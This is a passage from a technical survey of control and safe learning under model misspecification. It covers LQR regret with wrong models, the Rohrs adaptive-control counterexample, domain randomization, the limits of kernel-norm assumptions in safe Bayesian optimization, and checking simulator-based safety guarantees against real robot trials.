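The error in deployment is then at most 17e² plus the error from finite data. With unlimited data, the error of ordinary least squares never exceeds M·e², so the new guarantee is better only if M is above 17. A variant reduces the factor to 10 but converges more slowly. If e is unknown, τ can be chosen from the data. The main obstacle is computation, because the condition on disagreement makes the problem non-convex and non-smooth, and probably intractable as stated. The guarantee also needs a model that is close to the truth everywhere. If a model is close only on average over the training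 distribution, no method that must choose from the class can always avoid the amplification.

Amortila and colleagues also apply the method to learning a policy from recorded data. Suppose no policy visits any combination of state and action more than C times as often as it appears in the data. The bound on the loss caused by model error is then proportional to e, compared with e√C for the standard algorithm.

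### The linear quadratic regulator with a wrong model

To see what a model error costs in control, researchers often study the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). The system is linear,

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,

and each step costs x'Qx + u'Ru, where the matrices Q and R set the weights of state deviations and control effort. If A and B are known, the best controller multiplies the state by a fixed gain matrix, which the engineer calculates by solving the Riccati equation.

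In the one-dimensional system x_{t+1} = ax_t + u_t + w_t, let the noise have variance 1 and each step cost x² + u². If the true value of a is 1, the best controller is u = −0.618x, with an average cost of 1.618 per step. An engineer whose model has a = 1.1 would instead choose a gain of 0.703, which raises the average cost on the real system to 1.639, an excess of 0.021. With a = 1.2 in the model, the excess is 0.084, so doubling a small model error roughly quadruples the excess cost.

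The regret after T steps is the total cost minus T times the best possible average cost. A controller that keeps using a = 1.1 adds 0.021 to the regret at every step, so the regret reaches 21 after 1,000 steps and 21,000 after a million.

Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, analyse a controller that keeps learning but can only choose among slightly wrong models. It represents A and B as a weighted sum of a few basis matrices, which might come from earlier data on similar machines. A distance d between 0 and 1 measures how far the assumed basis is from the true one. The controller works in rounds:

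1. Start with a gain that is known to stabilize the system.
2. Run the current gain for one round, adding random inputs if the noise alone doesn't reveal all the weights.
3. Estimate the weights from that round by least squares, and calculate the best gain for the resulting model.
4. Make the next round twice as long. If the state or the gain ever exceeds a preset limit, return to the first gain permanently.

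If the controller needs random inputs, the expected regret is at most

c₀ log²T + c₁ √T log T + c₂ √d · T.

If the ordinary noise is informative enough, it is at most

c₁ log²T + c₂ d² · T,

with different constants. Both bounds contain a term that is linear in time and disappears only when d = 0. Halving d reduces that term by 29% in the first bound and by 75% in the second. The constants depend on the system in ways the theorems leave unspecified, so an engineer can use the bounds to understand the trend but not to calculate the loss.

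A slightly wrong model can do better than learning every entry of A and B from scratch, but only for a limited time. Learning from scratch gives regret that grows as √T, which is larger at first than the small linear term from the wrong basis, and smaller later. Ignoring logarithms, halving d keeps the wrong basis better for about twice as long under the first bound and 16 times as long under the second.

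Lee and colleagues simulated a cart balancing a pole, with 20 unknown entries in A and B but only five weights in the basis. With d between 0.1 and 0.2 and no random inputs, the regret began far below that of learning from scratch but later exceeded it. With a sixth weight that required random inputs, the regret quickly exceeded that of learning from scratch even at d = 0.05. A basis learned from five related carts had d = 0.20 and again did better than learning from scratch only when there was little data. The simulations did not meet the theorems' strict conditions, but they followed the predicted trends.

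The same trade-off appears between the line, which has a fixed error, and the cubic model, which has one more coefficient to estimate. With fewer than about 44 samples, the line predicts better on average, even at x = 3, where the cubic model's estimate is extremely noisy. An engineer with 30 samples may therefore prefer the line, but its narrow interval is not a reliable measure of the real uncertainty.

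Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the full model in parallel and switching to it once its uncertainty falls below the known limit on the basis error, but they leave the analysis to future work. Switching would remove the linear term in their setting because the real system is linear and the full model can represent it. A walking robot is nonlinear, so the full linear model would also be wrong.

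### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

Control engineers had learned about this danger decades earlier. In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein published a counterexample to the stability proofs for adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains during operation. The proofs assumed that the engineer knew an upper limit on the number of state variables in the system. Their controller was designed for a system with one state variable and the transfer function 2/(s + 1), which responds to a change in about a second. The real system also had a fast part, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which settles about fifteen times faster.

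The seemingly negligible fast part makes the real system unstable above a feedback gain of about 17, whereas the simple model is stable for every positive gain. In the simulations, a constant target and a small oscillating disturbance in the measurement were enough to make the gain drift upwards. The controller worked well for a long time and then became unstable. The drift comes from the adjustment rule, which multiplies the tracking error by the measured output. Both contain the disturbance, so the product contains its square, whose average is positive however small the disturbance is.

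Karl Johan Åström replied in 1983 that a constant target determines only one combination of the two adjustable gains, so the gains can drift together without visibly worsening performance. A target that keeps changing, slowly enough for the simple model to be accurate, prevents this drift. Other researchers changed the adjustment rule. Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović added a leakage term that constantly pulls the gains back, and others stopped the adjustment whenever the error was no larger than the expected disturbance. With such changes, engineers could prove that all signals stay bounded if the unmodelled part is small enough, but they generally could no longer claim that the tracking error goes to zero.

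### Three ways to design with an uncertain model

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compare three ways of designing an LQR controller from N experiments:

- *Certainty equivalence* treats the point estimate as the true system.
- *Robust control* considers every model in a confidence region. It minimizes the largest excess cost compared with the best controller for each model.
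- *Domain randomization* minimizes the average cost over models drawn from a distribution, in this case a uniform one over the same region.

Their one-dimensional example has a = 1.05 and a cost of x² + 1,000u², which penalizes control heavily. The engineer's estimate of a is 1.01. If the confidence region runs from 0.92 to 1.10, minimizing each criterion numerically gives the following gains k in u = −kx.

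| Design | Gain | Average cost on the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Best controller for a = 1.05 | 0.106 | 112 |
| Certainty equivalence | 0.042 | infinite |
| Domain randomization | 0.128 | 116 |
| Robust control | 0.138 | 119 |

The certainty-equivalent gain gives a closed-loop factor of about 1.008, so the state doubles roughly every 92 steps. The other two designs avoid this because they must stabilize every model in the region. In domain randomization, the average cost is infinite if the gain leaves any sizeable share of the sampled models unstable. Optimizing the average is less cautious than optimizing the worst case, and here it achieves a lower cost.

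With many experiments, certainty equivalence becomes competitive. Fujinami and colleagues prove that the excess cost falls as 1/N for all three designs, but with different factors. Up to constants, certainty equivalence and domain randomization reach the best possible factor, which is the sum of the contributions from each parameter's error. In the bound for robust control, the factor is the largest contribution times the number of parameters. If four parameters contribute 4, 1, 1 and 1, the factor is 7 for the first two designs and 16 for robust control. Fujinami and colleagues believe that robust control really is less efficient, but they have not proved a matching lower bound.

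The methods rank differently when data is scarce. For certainty equivalence, the number of experiments needed before the bounds apply grows with the tenth power of a measure of how hard the system is to control. For domain randomization it grows with the eleventh power, and for robust control it can grow much more slowly if one controller stabilizes a wide range of models. In simulations of a system with three state variables, repeated 500 times, both robust control and domain randomization stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. The theory explains this for robust control but not yet for domain randomization.

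All these efficiency results assume the real system is linear and belongs to the model class. Fujinami and colleagues consider robustness to misspecification a key reason for the success of domain randomization in robotics, but leave the theory of that robustness to future work. If the confidence region is wrong, all three designs can fail together. Suppose a wrong model class produces a region that runs only from 1.00 to 1.02. Domain randomization then chooses a gain of 0.045, and robust control chooses 0.046. In both cases the real closed-loop coefficient is above 1, so the state grows without limit. Sampling more models from the region would not change this.

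In *Learning convex bounds for linear quadratic control policy synthesis*, Umenberger and Schön (2018) draw models from a Bayesian posterior, discard the least probable ones and those that no controller could stabilize, and minimize the average cost over the rest. This problem is non-convex, so their method solves a series of convex approximations, each an upper bound on the cost, and usually reaches a local optimum. They tested it in simulation and on a real inverted pendulum. The posterior comes from a linear model with Gaussian noise, so like any other posterior, it can concentrate on a wrong model.

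One of their theorems is useful even when the model class is wrong. If, under the chosen controller, one quadratic Lyapunov function (a measure of distance from the target) shrinks at every step for all sampled models, it also shrinks for every mixture of them. An engineer can therefore choose models that surround the real system instead of drawing them from a narrow posterior.

For the curve from the beginning of the section,

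x + 0.1x³ = (1 + 0.1x²) · x,

so between −3 and 3 it behaves like a line whose slope varies between 1 and 1.9. The controller u = −1.45x multiplies the state by a factor between −0.45 and 0.45 for every slope in that range. Apart from noise, x² therefore shrinks at every step, even though the slope changes as the state moves. Two linear models, with slopes of 1 and 1.9, are enough to prove this, and neither of them is correct. The proof needs the number 1.9, which the data between −1 and 1 cannot provide. The engineer has to get it from physics, from data over the full range, or from a known limit on how quickly the function can bend.

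**Finding the controller with the lowest average cost.** Averaging over many models makes the LQR problem non-convex, so an optimizer might stop at a poor controller. Two papers prove that gradient methods avoid this under restrictive conditions. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) draw a fixed set of models once and use gradient descent on the average cost over that set. The method reaches the best gain for the set if the models are similar enough. In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) draw new models at every step. They prove that the gain comes within any chosen margin of the optimum for the whole distribution if each step uses enough models. In their experiments, this method produced better controllers than a fixed set did with equal computing effort,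 and the results varied less between runs.

The models must be extremely similar for the guarantees to apply. For the one-dimensional system with a = 1 and a cost of x² + u², the conditions allow the models to differ by only about 0.00000014 in the first paper and 0.0000008 in the second. Practical randomization ranges are far wider. Both papers also take the distribution of models as given and show that an optimizer can find the best gain for it. The real system may lie outside that distribution.

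### What continuity results guarantee

Kara and Yüksel, in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, study when a controller designed for a nearly correct model is nearly optimal on the real system. They consider a sequence of models that approaches the real system. Their setting is more general than LQR. The system can be nonlinear, the controller may see only noisy measurements, and the goal is to minimize expected total cost, with later costs counting less. A model is a *transition kernel*, which gives the distribution of the next state for every state and action.

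Whether a controller designed for an incorrect model approaches optimal performance as the model improves depends on how the models converge to the real system. Convergence in total variation means that the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state goes to zero. Kara and Yüksel prove that, under mild assumptions, the model's optimal cost then converges to the real system's optimal cost. They use such results to show when the cost of applying the model's controller to the real system also converges to that optimum. They also bound the loss from a given mismatch between the model and the system.

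Total variation is often too strict. Suppose a system has no noise and the model predicts a next state of 1.001 when the true one is 1. The predicted and true distributions put all their probability on different points, so the total variation distance between them is as large as possible, however small the error is. *Weak convergence* requires only that the averages of bounded, continuous functions of the next state converge, which they do here as the error shrinks to zero. Models learned from data usually approach the truth in this weaker sense, but theorems that rely on it need additional conditions on the dynamics and the measurements.

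Suppose a robot's foot lands exactly on the edge of a ledge, where it slips off, and the n-th model places the foot 1/n millimetres inside the edge. The predicted positions converge to the true one, but every model predicts a safe step while the real robot falls every time, because the outcome changes abruptly at the edge. If the foot placement also has a random error of about a millimetre, spread smoothly around its mean, the models converge in total variation, so the predicted probability of a fall converges to the true one.

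These convergence results require the models to approach the real system at every state and action, including those without data. More data between −1 and 1 will not bring the fitted line closer to the curve at x = 3. The results also don't apply when no model in a fixed class is correct, because the distance to the real system then stays above zero. The engineer can let the class grow with the data, for example by adding higher powers of x, and collect data over the whole range of use. If the class stays fixed, only a bound on the loss from a given mismatch helps, and using one requires an upper bound on how far the model is from the real system.

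## Safety bounds that need a known smoothness constant

Gaussian process regression can bound how far a model is from the real system, but only if the engineer knows how rough the unknown function can be. Engineers use it to tune controllers on real machines, where every trial has to be safe. Suppose the walking robot has a gain the engineer can set between 0 and 10. Let f(x) be the lowest height of the trunk during a run with gain x, in centimetres above the permitted minimum. A gain is safe if f(x) is at least zero, and the engineer can learn f only by trying gains.

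A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at gains x and x′. Gaussian process regression uses the measurements so far to calculate a prediction m(x) and a standard deviation s(x), which is small near the tested gains and grows away from them. The error band is m(x) ± c·s(x).

SafeOpt, a safe Bayesian optimization algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, tries only gains whose whole band is on the safe side of the limit. It starts from gains known to be safe. At each step, it tries the most uncertain of the safe gains that might be the best or might show that more gains are safe. A controller can choose single actions by the same rule.

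### The error bound and its inputs

The band contains f at every gain and after every trial, with confidence at least 1 − β, if

c = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/β)).

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, take this formula from results in a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori. It has three main inputs:

- The kernel determines K, the matrix of covariances between the tested gains.
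- R is the noise level. The noise must have mean zero given the past, and its extreme values must be no more likely than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The regression itself uses an assumed noise variance λ.
- B is an upper limit on the norm of f in the kernel's function space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

The norm measures roughness. For the kernel exp(−|x − x′|) on an interval from a to b, it is given by

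‖f‖² = ½ ∫ (f(x)² + f′(x)²) dx + ½ (f(a)² + f(b)²),

so steep slopes make it large. On the interval from −1 to 1, sin(2πx) has a norm of 4.5, and doubling the frequency raises it to 8.9.

A function's norm depends on the kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists norms of 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7 for sin(2πx) under three increasingly smooth Matérn kernels. The norm of |x| is 1.53 under the first kernel but infinite under the other two, because |x| has a kink at zero. The robot's score can also have kinks, since the moment when the trunk is lowest may change abruptly with the gain. If it does have kinks, no finite B would be correct under a smoother kernel.

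A wrong length scale can also make a function's norm infinite. The squared exponential kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the length scale. Under this kernel, a bump of the same shape has an infinite norm if its own length scale is less than about 0.71ℓ.

### Why data cannot supply the norm limit

Suppose the engineer measures f = 1 at gains 3 and 4, without noise, and uses the kernel exp(−|x − x′|). Of all functions through these two points, the kernel interpolant m has the smallest norm, 1.21, so the norm of f is at least 1.21. The data give no upper bound on it.

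Without noise, the half-width of the band is s(x)·√(B² − ‖m‖²). At gain 4.5, the prediction is 0.61 and s is 0.80. With B = 1.3, the band runs from 0.23 to 0.99 centimetres, so the engineer would try this gain. With B = 2, it runs from −0.66 to 1.87 centimetres. This band is exact, because a function with a norm of 2 passes through both measurements and equals −0.66 at gain 4.5. If that is the true function, an engineer who chose B = 1.3 would make an unsafe trial.

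More data doesn't automatically correct a wrong value of B. The standard deviation s(x) depends on where the engineer measured but not on the measured values, so a surprising result doesn't widen it. The band narrows with more measurements whether or not B is right, much as a posterior can concentrate on a wrong model.

More data raise the lower bound on the norm of f. For sin(2πx) between −1 and 1, the norm of the interpolating function is 4.04 with nine evenly spaced points, 4.38 with 17 and 4.47 with 33. But a function can pass through the same 33 points, have a spike of height 1 between two of them, and have a norm of 7.2. With noisy data, even the lower bound can fail, because an interpolating function that follows the noise can be rougher than f.

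### Experiments with a limit that is too low

Older formulas for c gave such wide bands that programmers commonly replaced c with a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. In the robot example with B = 2, R = 0.1 centimetres, λ = 0.01 and β = 1%, the formula gives c = 6.3 after two measurements.

Fiedler and colleagues tested the constant 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the band contained the whole function. On average, it did not in 27% of the data sets. The failure rate differed greatly between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

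The published version of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also reports results from running SafeOpt itself on 100 functions with a norm of 10, with 10,000 runs per function and setting. Each run started from two safe points, and the versions with a norm limit used β = 1%. The last row is for LoSBO, an alternative described below.

| Setting | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Runs that did not start | Final performance |
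|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant c = 2 | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5, too low | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| B = 10, correct | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| B = 20, too high | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

When the limit B is 2.5, only a quarter of the true norm, the average rate of 0.86% is still below the permitted 1%. But the guarantee is meant to hold for every function within the limit, and an engineer has only one function, which may be the one with unsafe trials in 13.4% of runs. A benchmark that reports only the average would not show this risk.

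Choosing a very large B for safety isn't practical either. Even with the correct limit, 30% of runs did not start, and doubling the limit raised this to 68%. Engineers have no good way to judge which value would be cautious. Mathematicians have several formulas for the norm, including one that expresses it as an energy with more weight on high frequencies, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which someone has used one to turn engineering knowledge into a numerical limit. Engineers also can't try out values of B on the machine when every failure is serious.

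They conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms should not rely on a known norm bound for safety, at least where any failure is unacceptable. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) make a stronger statement to control engineers, that nobody can currently ensure these algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on such a bound.

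### Using a slope limit instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), which replaces the norm limit with two other numbers. The Lipschitz constant L limits the slope of f, and E limits the size of the measurement noise. If a trial at gain x gives the value y, then f(x) is at least y − E, and f can fall by at most L for each unit of distance. Another gain x′ is therefore safe if

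y − E − L·|x′ − x| ≥ 0.

Suppose the engineer measures 1 centimetre at gain 4 and sets E = 0.1. If L = 1.5 centimetres per unit of gain, all gains up to 4.6 are safe, but if L = 4, only gains up to 4.225 are safe. The function with a norm of 2 drops by 1.66 centimetres between gains 4 and 4.5, so its slope is steeper than 3.3 somewhere and L = 1.5 would be too small for it.

If both limits are correct, every trial is safe with certainty, not only with high probability. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe gain to try next, so a bad kernel can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. The original SafeOpt already uses a Lipschitz constant to extend its safe region, so LoSBO drops one assumption and adds only the noise limit. However, LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually explores everything it can safely reach.

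If two measurements differ by more than L·|x − x′| + 2E, at least one of the limits L and E is wrong. No set of measurements can show that both are right, because f may be steep between the tested gains. Estimating L from trials also requires trials that are already safe. The advantage of L over the norm is that it has a physical meaning, here centimetres of height per unit of gain, so engineers can derive it from physics or from a detailed simulation, provided the simulation reproduces the slopes correctly. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the steepest slope from the known function and added 10%. Most engineers would have a far less accurate L, so the 90.9% is probably optimistic.

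For a robot that can topple, the score may jump at the gain where it starts to fall, and then no finite L exists. The guarantee also assumes that the noise never exceeds E, but normally distributed noise has no upper limit. Even when the noise stays within E, the guarantee applies to f, and a single run can be up to E worse. Requiring f to be at least E instead of zero then keeps every run above the permitted height.

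### Estimating the norm from random functions

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, keep the norm but estimate it during the search. A neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, first suggests a value for B. The algorithm then generates many random functions that fit the measurements and calculates their norms. It accepts B if

B ≥ average norm + (largest norm − smallest norm) · √(ln(2/β)/(2q)),

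where q is the number of random functions. Otherwise it generates more of them, and if B still fails after a set maximum, it multiplies B by a safety factor.

The accepted B exceeds the true norm with probability at least 1 − β if the true norm is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions. This condition replaces the known limit, and the engineer cannot check it without knowing the true norm. Generating more random functions makes their average norm more precise but gives no new information about f. The roughness of the random functions depends partly on a limit the engineer sets for their random coefficients. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that some functions violate the condition, especially very rough functions when there are few measurements.

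For a function with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable B was 5.71 with five measurements, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. In another test the true norm was 2, and SafeOpt and PACSBO both started from an assumption that was too optimistic. SafeOpt, with B = 0.4, made unsafe trials, while PACSBO stayed safe. However, Tokmak and colleagues note that the probabilistic bound means little when the coefficient limit is this low, so PACSBO's safety here depends on the neural network's estimate.

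They also tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, and had no failures in 15 trials. Even 15 independent runs of a single fixed policy without a failure would only bound the failure probability at 26%, with β = 1%. A safety proof for the complete algorithm remains future work.

### Extrapolating from dense measurements

The estimator by Wenzel and colleagues uses the way the interpolating function's norm rises as the measurements become denser. If f is somewhat smoother than the kernel's space requires, the gap between the squared norms of f and the interpolating function shrinks like a power of the spacing h. This faster convergence for smoother functions is called superconvergence. The first algorithm therefore fits

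‖m‖² ≈ C − A·h^p

to results from several grids and takes √C as the norm of f. For the sine above, fitting this curve to the squared norms from nine, 17 and 33 points gives 4.502, and the true value is 4.499.

A second algorithm is meant to give an upper limit on the norm. It measures how much the interpolating function changes from one grid to the next, fits the rate at which these changes shrink, and adds up the changes expected on all finer grids. Wenzel and colleagues tested both algorithms with up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. They write that the second always gave an upper limit where the true norm was known, but in their own results for sin(2πx) under the least smooth kernel, it gave 4.49873, slightly below the true 4.49880. The error is negligible, but it shows that the result is an estimate and not a guaranteed limit.

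Instead of requiring a known norm, this approach assumes that f has the extra smoothness and that the grids are fine enough for the predicted trend to have begun. Engineers can partly test both assumptions. If f lies outside the kernel's space, the norms keep growing as the grid gets finer. An unexpected fitted exponent is also a warning. But these tests would miss a narrow spike between the grid points that is smooth enough to satisfy the first assumption.

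The method also needs measurements that are free of noise and safe at every grid point, which rules out tuning the real robot, so it suits functions that a computer can evaluate. Wenzel and colleagues applied it to a chemical reactor controller that solves an optimization problem at every step. Replacing this controller with a faster approximation requires knowing the approximation's largest error. They estimated a norm of 45.96, built an approximation from 50 points, and found no violation of the resulting error bound on a 100 by 100 grid. The method does not yet cover the squared exponential kernel, and the dense grids limit it to a few dimensions.

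### Bounds for other kinds of noise

*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the noise assumption. Its bounds cover noise with a fixed limit, noise with heavier tails than the normal distribution, and noise for which only the variance is known. One result allows correlated noise if the engineer can bound its covariances. An engineer can partly check these assumptions by testing the same safe gain many times, although rare extreme values may not appear.

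The new bound accounts for uncertainty about f separately from the effect of the noise, which can make the band much narrower. In the robot example with B = 2 and gain 4.5, the earlier formula gives ±5.0 centimetres, while the new bound gives about ±2.0 centimetres for independent noise with normal-like tails. If the engineer knows only the variance of the noise, the new bound grows to tens of centimetres and is useless here.

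All these bounds still assume that the norm limit B is known. The term containing B contributes 1.6 of the ±2.0 centimetres, so an error in B now affects most of the band.

### Safe reinforcement learning with a known norm

In reinforcement learning, the unknown function is usually the system's dynamics. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw many possible dynamics models from a Gaussian process and look for a policy whose expected cost stays below a safety limit in all of them. If at least one model is close enough to the real system, the policy also meets the limit there. The method starts from a prior model, such as a simulator, and assumes a known bound B on the norm of the difference between that model and the real dynamics.

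B affects both the error band and the number of models. With d state variables, the method needs

M ≥ ln β / ln(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ)))

models, where φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. Even with φ = 0, four state variables, B = 2 and β = 1% require about 13,700 models, and B = 4 requires about 360 trillion. Vignola and colleagues take this rule from a 2026 theorem by Prajapat and colleagues, which concerns predictive control and makes the same assumption about the norm.

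They report that far fewer models are enough in practice, and they use ensembles of neural networks for larger problems. The safety proof covers neither shortcut. It also fails if B is too small, because the error band is then too narrow and the formula gives too few models.

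## Checking a simulator-based guarantee on the real system

Without a known smoothness constant to limit how far the model can be from the real system, an engineer can run the real system and compare the two. The walking robot's certificate needs this check because the 459 clean rollouts bound its violation probability at 1% only inside the simulator. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* assumes that the simulated dynamics exactly match the real ones. Domain randomization doesn't remove this assumption, since every variant still comes from the same simulator. For an inexact simulator, the paper adds a number α to the simulated failure probability, but the engineer has to supply α and can get it from real trials.

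### Pairing real runs with simulated ones

Suppose the engineer runs the robot on real ground and then simulates the same scenario, with the same slope, payload and starting posture. If the real run fails, the simulated run either fails too or passes. Therefore

V_real ≤ V_sim + V_miss,

where V_miss is the probability of a miss, meaning a scenario that the robot passes in the simulator but fails in reality. False alarms, in which only the simulated run fails, make the bound more cautious than necessary but never wrong.

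Each pair is one trial for V_miss, so the test bound applies. After 100 independent pairs without a miss, at β = 1%,

V_miss ≤ 1 − 0.01^(1/100) = 4.5%.

With 98% combined confidence, the robot's violation probability on real ground is then at most 1% + 4.5%, or 5.5%. A single miss among the 100 pairs would raise the 4.5% to 6.5%.

| Clean simulated rollouts | Simulated term | Total with 100 pairs | Total with 1,000 pairs |
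|---|---|---|---|
| 459 | 1% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 4,603 | 0.1% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| 46,050 | 0.01% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

More simulation reduces only the first term. With 100 pairs, running a hundred times as many rollouts lowers the total by one percentage point, and no number of rollouts brings it below 4.5%.

If none of the 100 real runs fails, those runs alone give a bound on V_real of 4.5% with 99% confidence, which is better than the 5.5% with 98% confidence obtained using the simulator. Pairing real runs with simulated ones improves on a direct test only if the policy sometimes fails in reality and the simulator predicts those failures. For example, suppose the robot fails in five of 100 real runs, the simulated robot fails in the same five scenarios, and the simulated failure rate, estimated from a very large number of rollouts, is 5%. The paired bound is then 9.5%, while the direct bound from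 the real runs is 12.6%. For a policy that almost never fails, the simulator is mainly useful before the hardware test, for finding and rejecting bad policies.

### What makes a pair valid

The real scenarios must be random draws from the conditions the robot will meet in use. If the engineer runs all the real trials on a flat lawn, the pairs give no information about misses on slopes. The simulated scenarios in the pairs must follow the same distribution as the large set of rollouts. Otherwise, V_sim needs one of the corrections for distribution shift.

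The engineer has to set up each simulated scenario from measurements made before the real run. Changing the friction afterwards until the simulated robot also falls removes a miss from the count without improving the simulator for new scenarios. The policy, the simulator and the definition of failure must stay fixed from the first pair to the last. If the engineer repairs the simulator after a miss, the earlier pairs become design data. A real run that an operator stops to prevent a fall counts as a failure. Runs that share the same randomly drawn ground or weather may count as only one sample.

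The two runs don't have to match in every detail. If nobody can measure the friction under each foot, the engineer can let the simulator draw it at random. The bound still holds because its derivation doesn't assume the runs are similar. But poor matching produces more misses. If real and simulated runs each fail 5% of the time but independently of each other, misses occur in 4.75% of pairs. Even with unlimited data, the bound is then 9.75%, almost twice the true failure rate.

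### Comparing overall results

An engineer can also compare failure rates without matching individual runs. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example with autonomous vehicles, in which a near-miss counts as a failure. Near-misses occur in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator fails the paper's accuracy check at the chosen levels of 0.02 and 0.05. The normal approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.6 to 2.9 percentage points for the difference (real minus simulated). The rates may therefore be equal, or the real rate may be more than twice the simulated one.

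*Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) uses a more lenient criterion. It calls the simulated and real results for a test condition consistent if a 95% interval for the difference in mean scores includes zero. Each condition has only twenty simulated and twenty real trials, so the interval can be very wide. With 14 simulated successes and ten real ones, the interval would run from about −10 to 50 percentage points, so the results would count as consistent. If all forty trials succeeded, the interval would contain only zero, although twenty real successes still allow a failure rate of up to 21% at β = 1%. The criterion can help compare two ways of reconstructing a scene in a simulator, which is the paper's aim, but it doesn't certify the simulator.

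The same paper also measures whether simulated and real trials stop at the same stage of a task. This can reveal simulator errors that comparing success rates would miss. Suppose a simulated gripper drops objects as often as the real gripper fails to grasp them. The success rates agree, but a new policy with a better grasp would improve only the real results.

### Adding the measured gap to the simulator

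In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames measure how large the simulator's errors are, which counting misses doesn't show, and add errors of that size to the simulator. They test the method on a quadruped and on the wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers can use remotely. Both simulators use a unicycle model, which has only a position and a heading as its state and takes a forward speed and a turning rate as inputs.

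1. Send the robot to a random position and give it a random command.
2. After one model step (0.1 seconds for the quadruped, 0.033 for the wheeled robots), measure the distance between the robot's actual state and the predicted one.
3. Let the robot follow the command for a second or more, so that the next comparison starts from a different place.
4. After N comparisons, take the largest distance, Λ. By the test bound, a new comparison exceeds Λ with probability at most ε.
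5. Add a random displacement of length up to Λ to every simulated step.
6. Test the controller in this modified simulator on randomly drawn layouts of obstacles and goals.

For the wheeled robots, 600 comparisons gave Λ = 0.198, which combines errors in position and heading and covers 99.5% of cases. The quadruped's value, from 100 comparisons, covers 97%. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames tried at least ten controller designs for each robot until they found one that met its goal in at least 99% of simulated runs. All three percentages hold with 95% confidence. Without further tuning, the controllers then succeeded in all 40 randomized hardware runs of the wheeled robots and all ten of the quadruped. At β = 1%, the hardware runs alone support failure bounds of 10.9% for the wheeled robots and 36.9% for the quadruped.

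The simulated 99% isn't proven to hold on hardware, because the bound on the gap covers only one step. A run can last 200 steps, so if the error has a 0.5% chance of exceeding Λ at each step, it does so once per run on average. Adding the probabilities over 200 steps shows that a chance of 0.005% per step would limit the chance of any such error in a run to 1%, but establishing that takes about 92,000 comparisons at β = 1%. The controller may also steer the robot into states that the random comparisons rarely covered. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames claim in their abstract that the method produces controllers with an arbitrarily high probability of safe behaviour on hardware. In the body of the paper, they argue only that a controller with good simulated results should likely do well on hardware.

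The simulator also draws each displacement independently, so it understates the effect of errors that persist, as correlated disturbances do. A steady drift of one centimetre per step takes a robot two metres off course in 200 steps. Over the same 200 steps, independent displacements spread evenly between one centimetre left and one centimetre right typically add up to only about eight centimetres.

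Comparing whole runs avoids both problems. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the real robot's trunk never drops more than 2 centimetres below the simulated one. The engineer can then require simulated runs to stay 2 centimetres above the permitted minimum. The probability that a new real run drops more than 2 centimetres below its simulated partner is at most 4.5%. The engineer again adds this to the simulated failure probability. The comparison includes all errors within a run, however they depend on each other, but each run counts as only one sample.

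A single Λ makes the disturbance equally large everywhere. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) replace it with a function of state and command, but they compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed random simulator, not with hardware. They cover the state space with small balls, run the simulator repeatedly from the centre of each ball with every possible command, and average the results. The gap function must be at least as large as the difference between this average and the model's prediction, plus allowances for sampling error and for the distance to the nearest centre.

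The method requires a finite set of commands, a limit on the simulator's variance, and Lipschitz constants for the model and the averaged simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues estimate the variance and the constants from data, so the guarantee depends on those estimates being large enough. The method also assumes that the simulator is close to reality.

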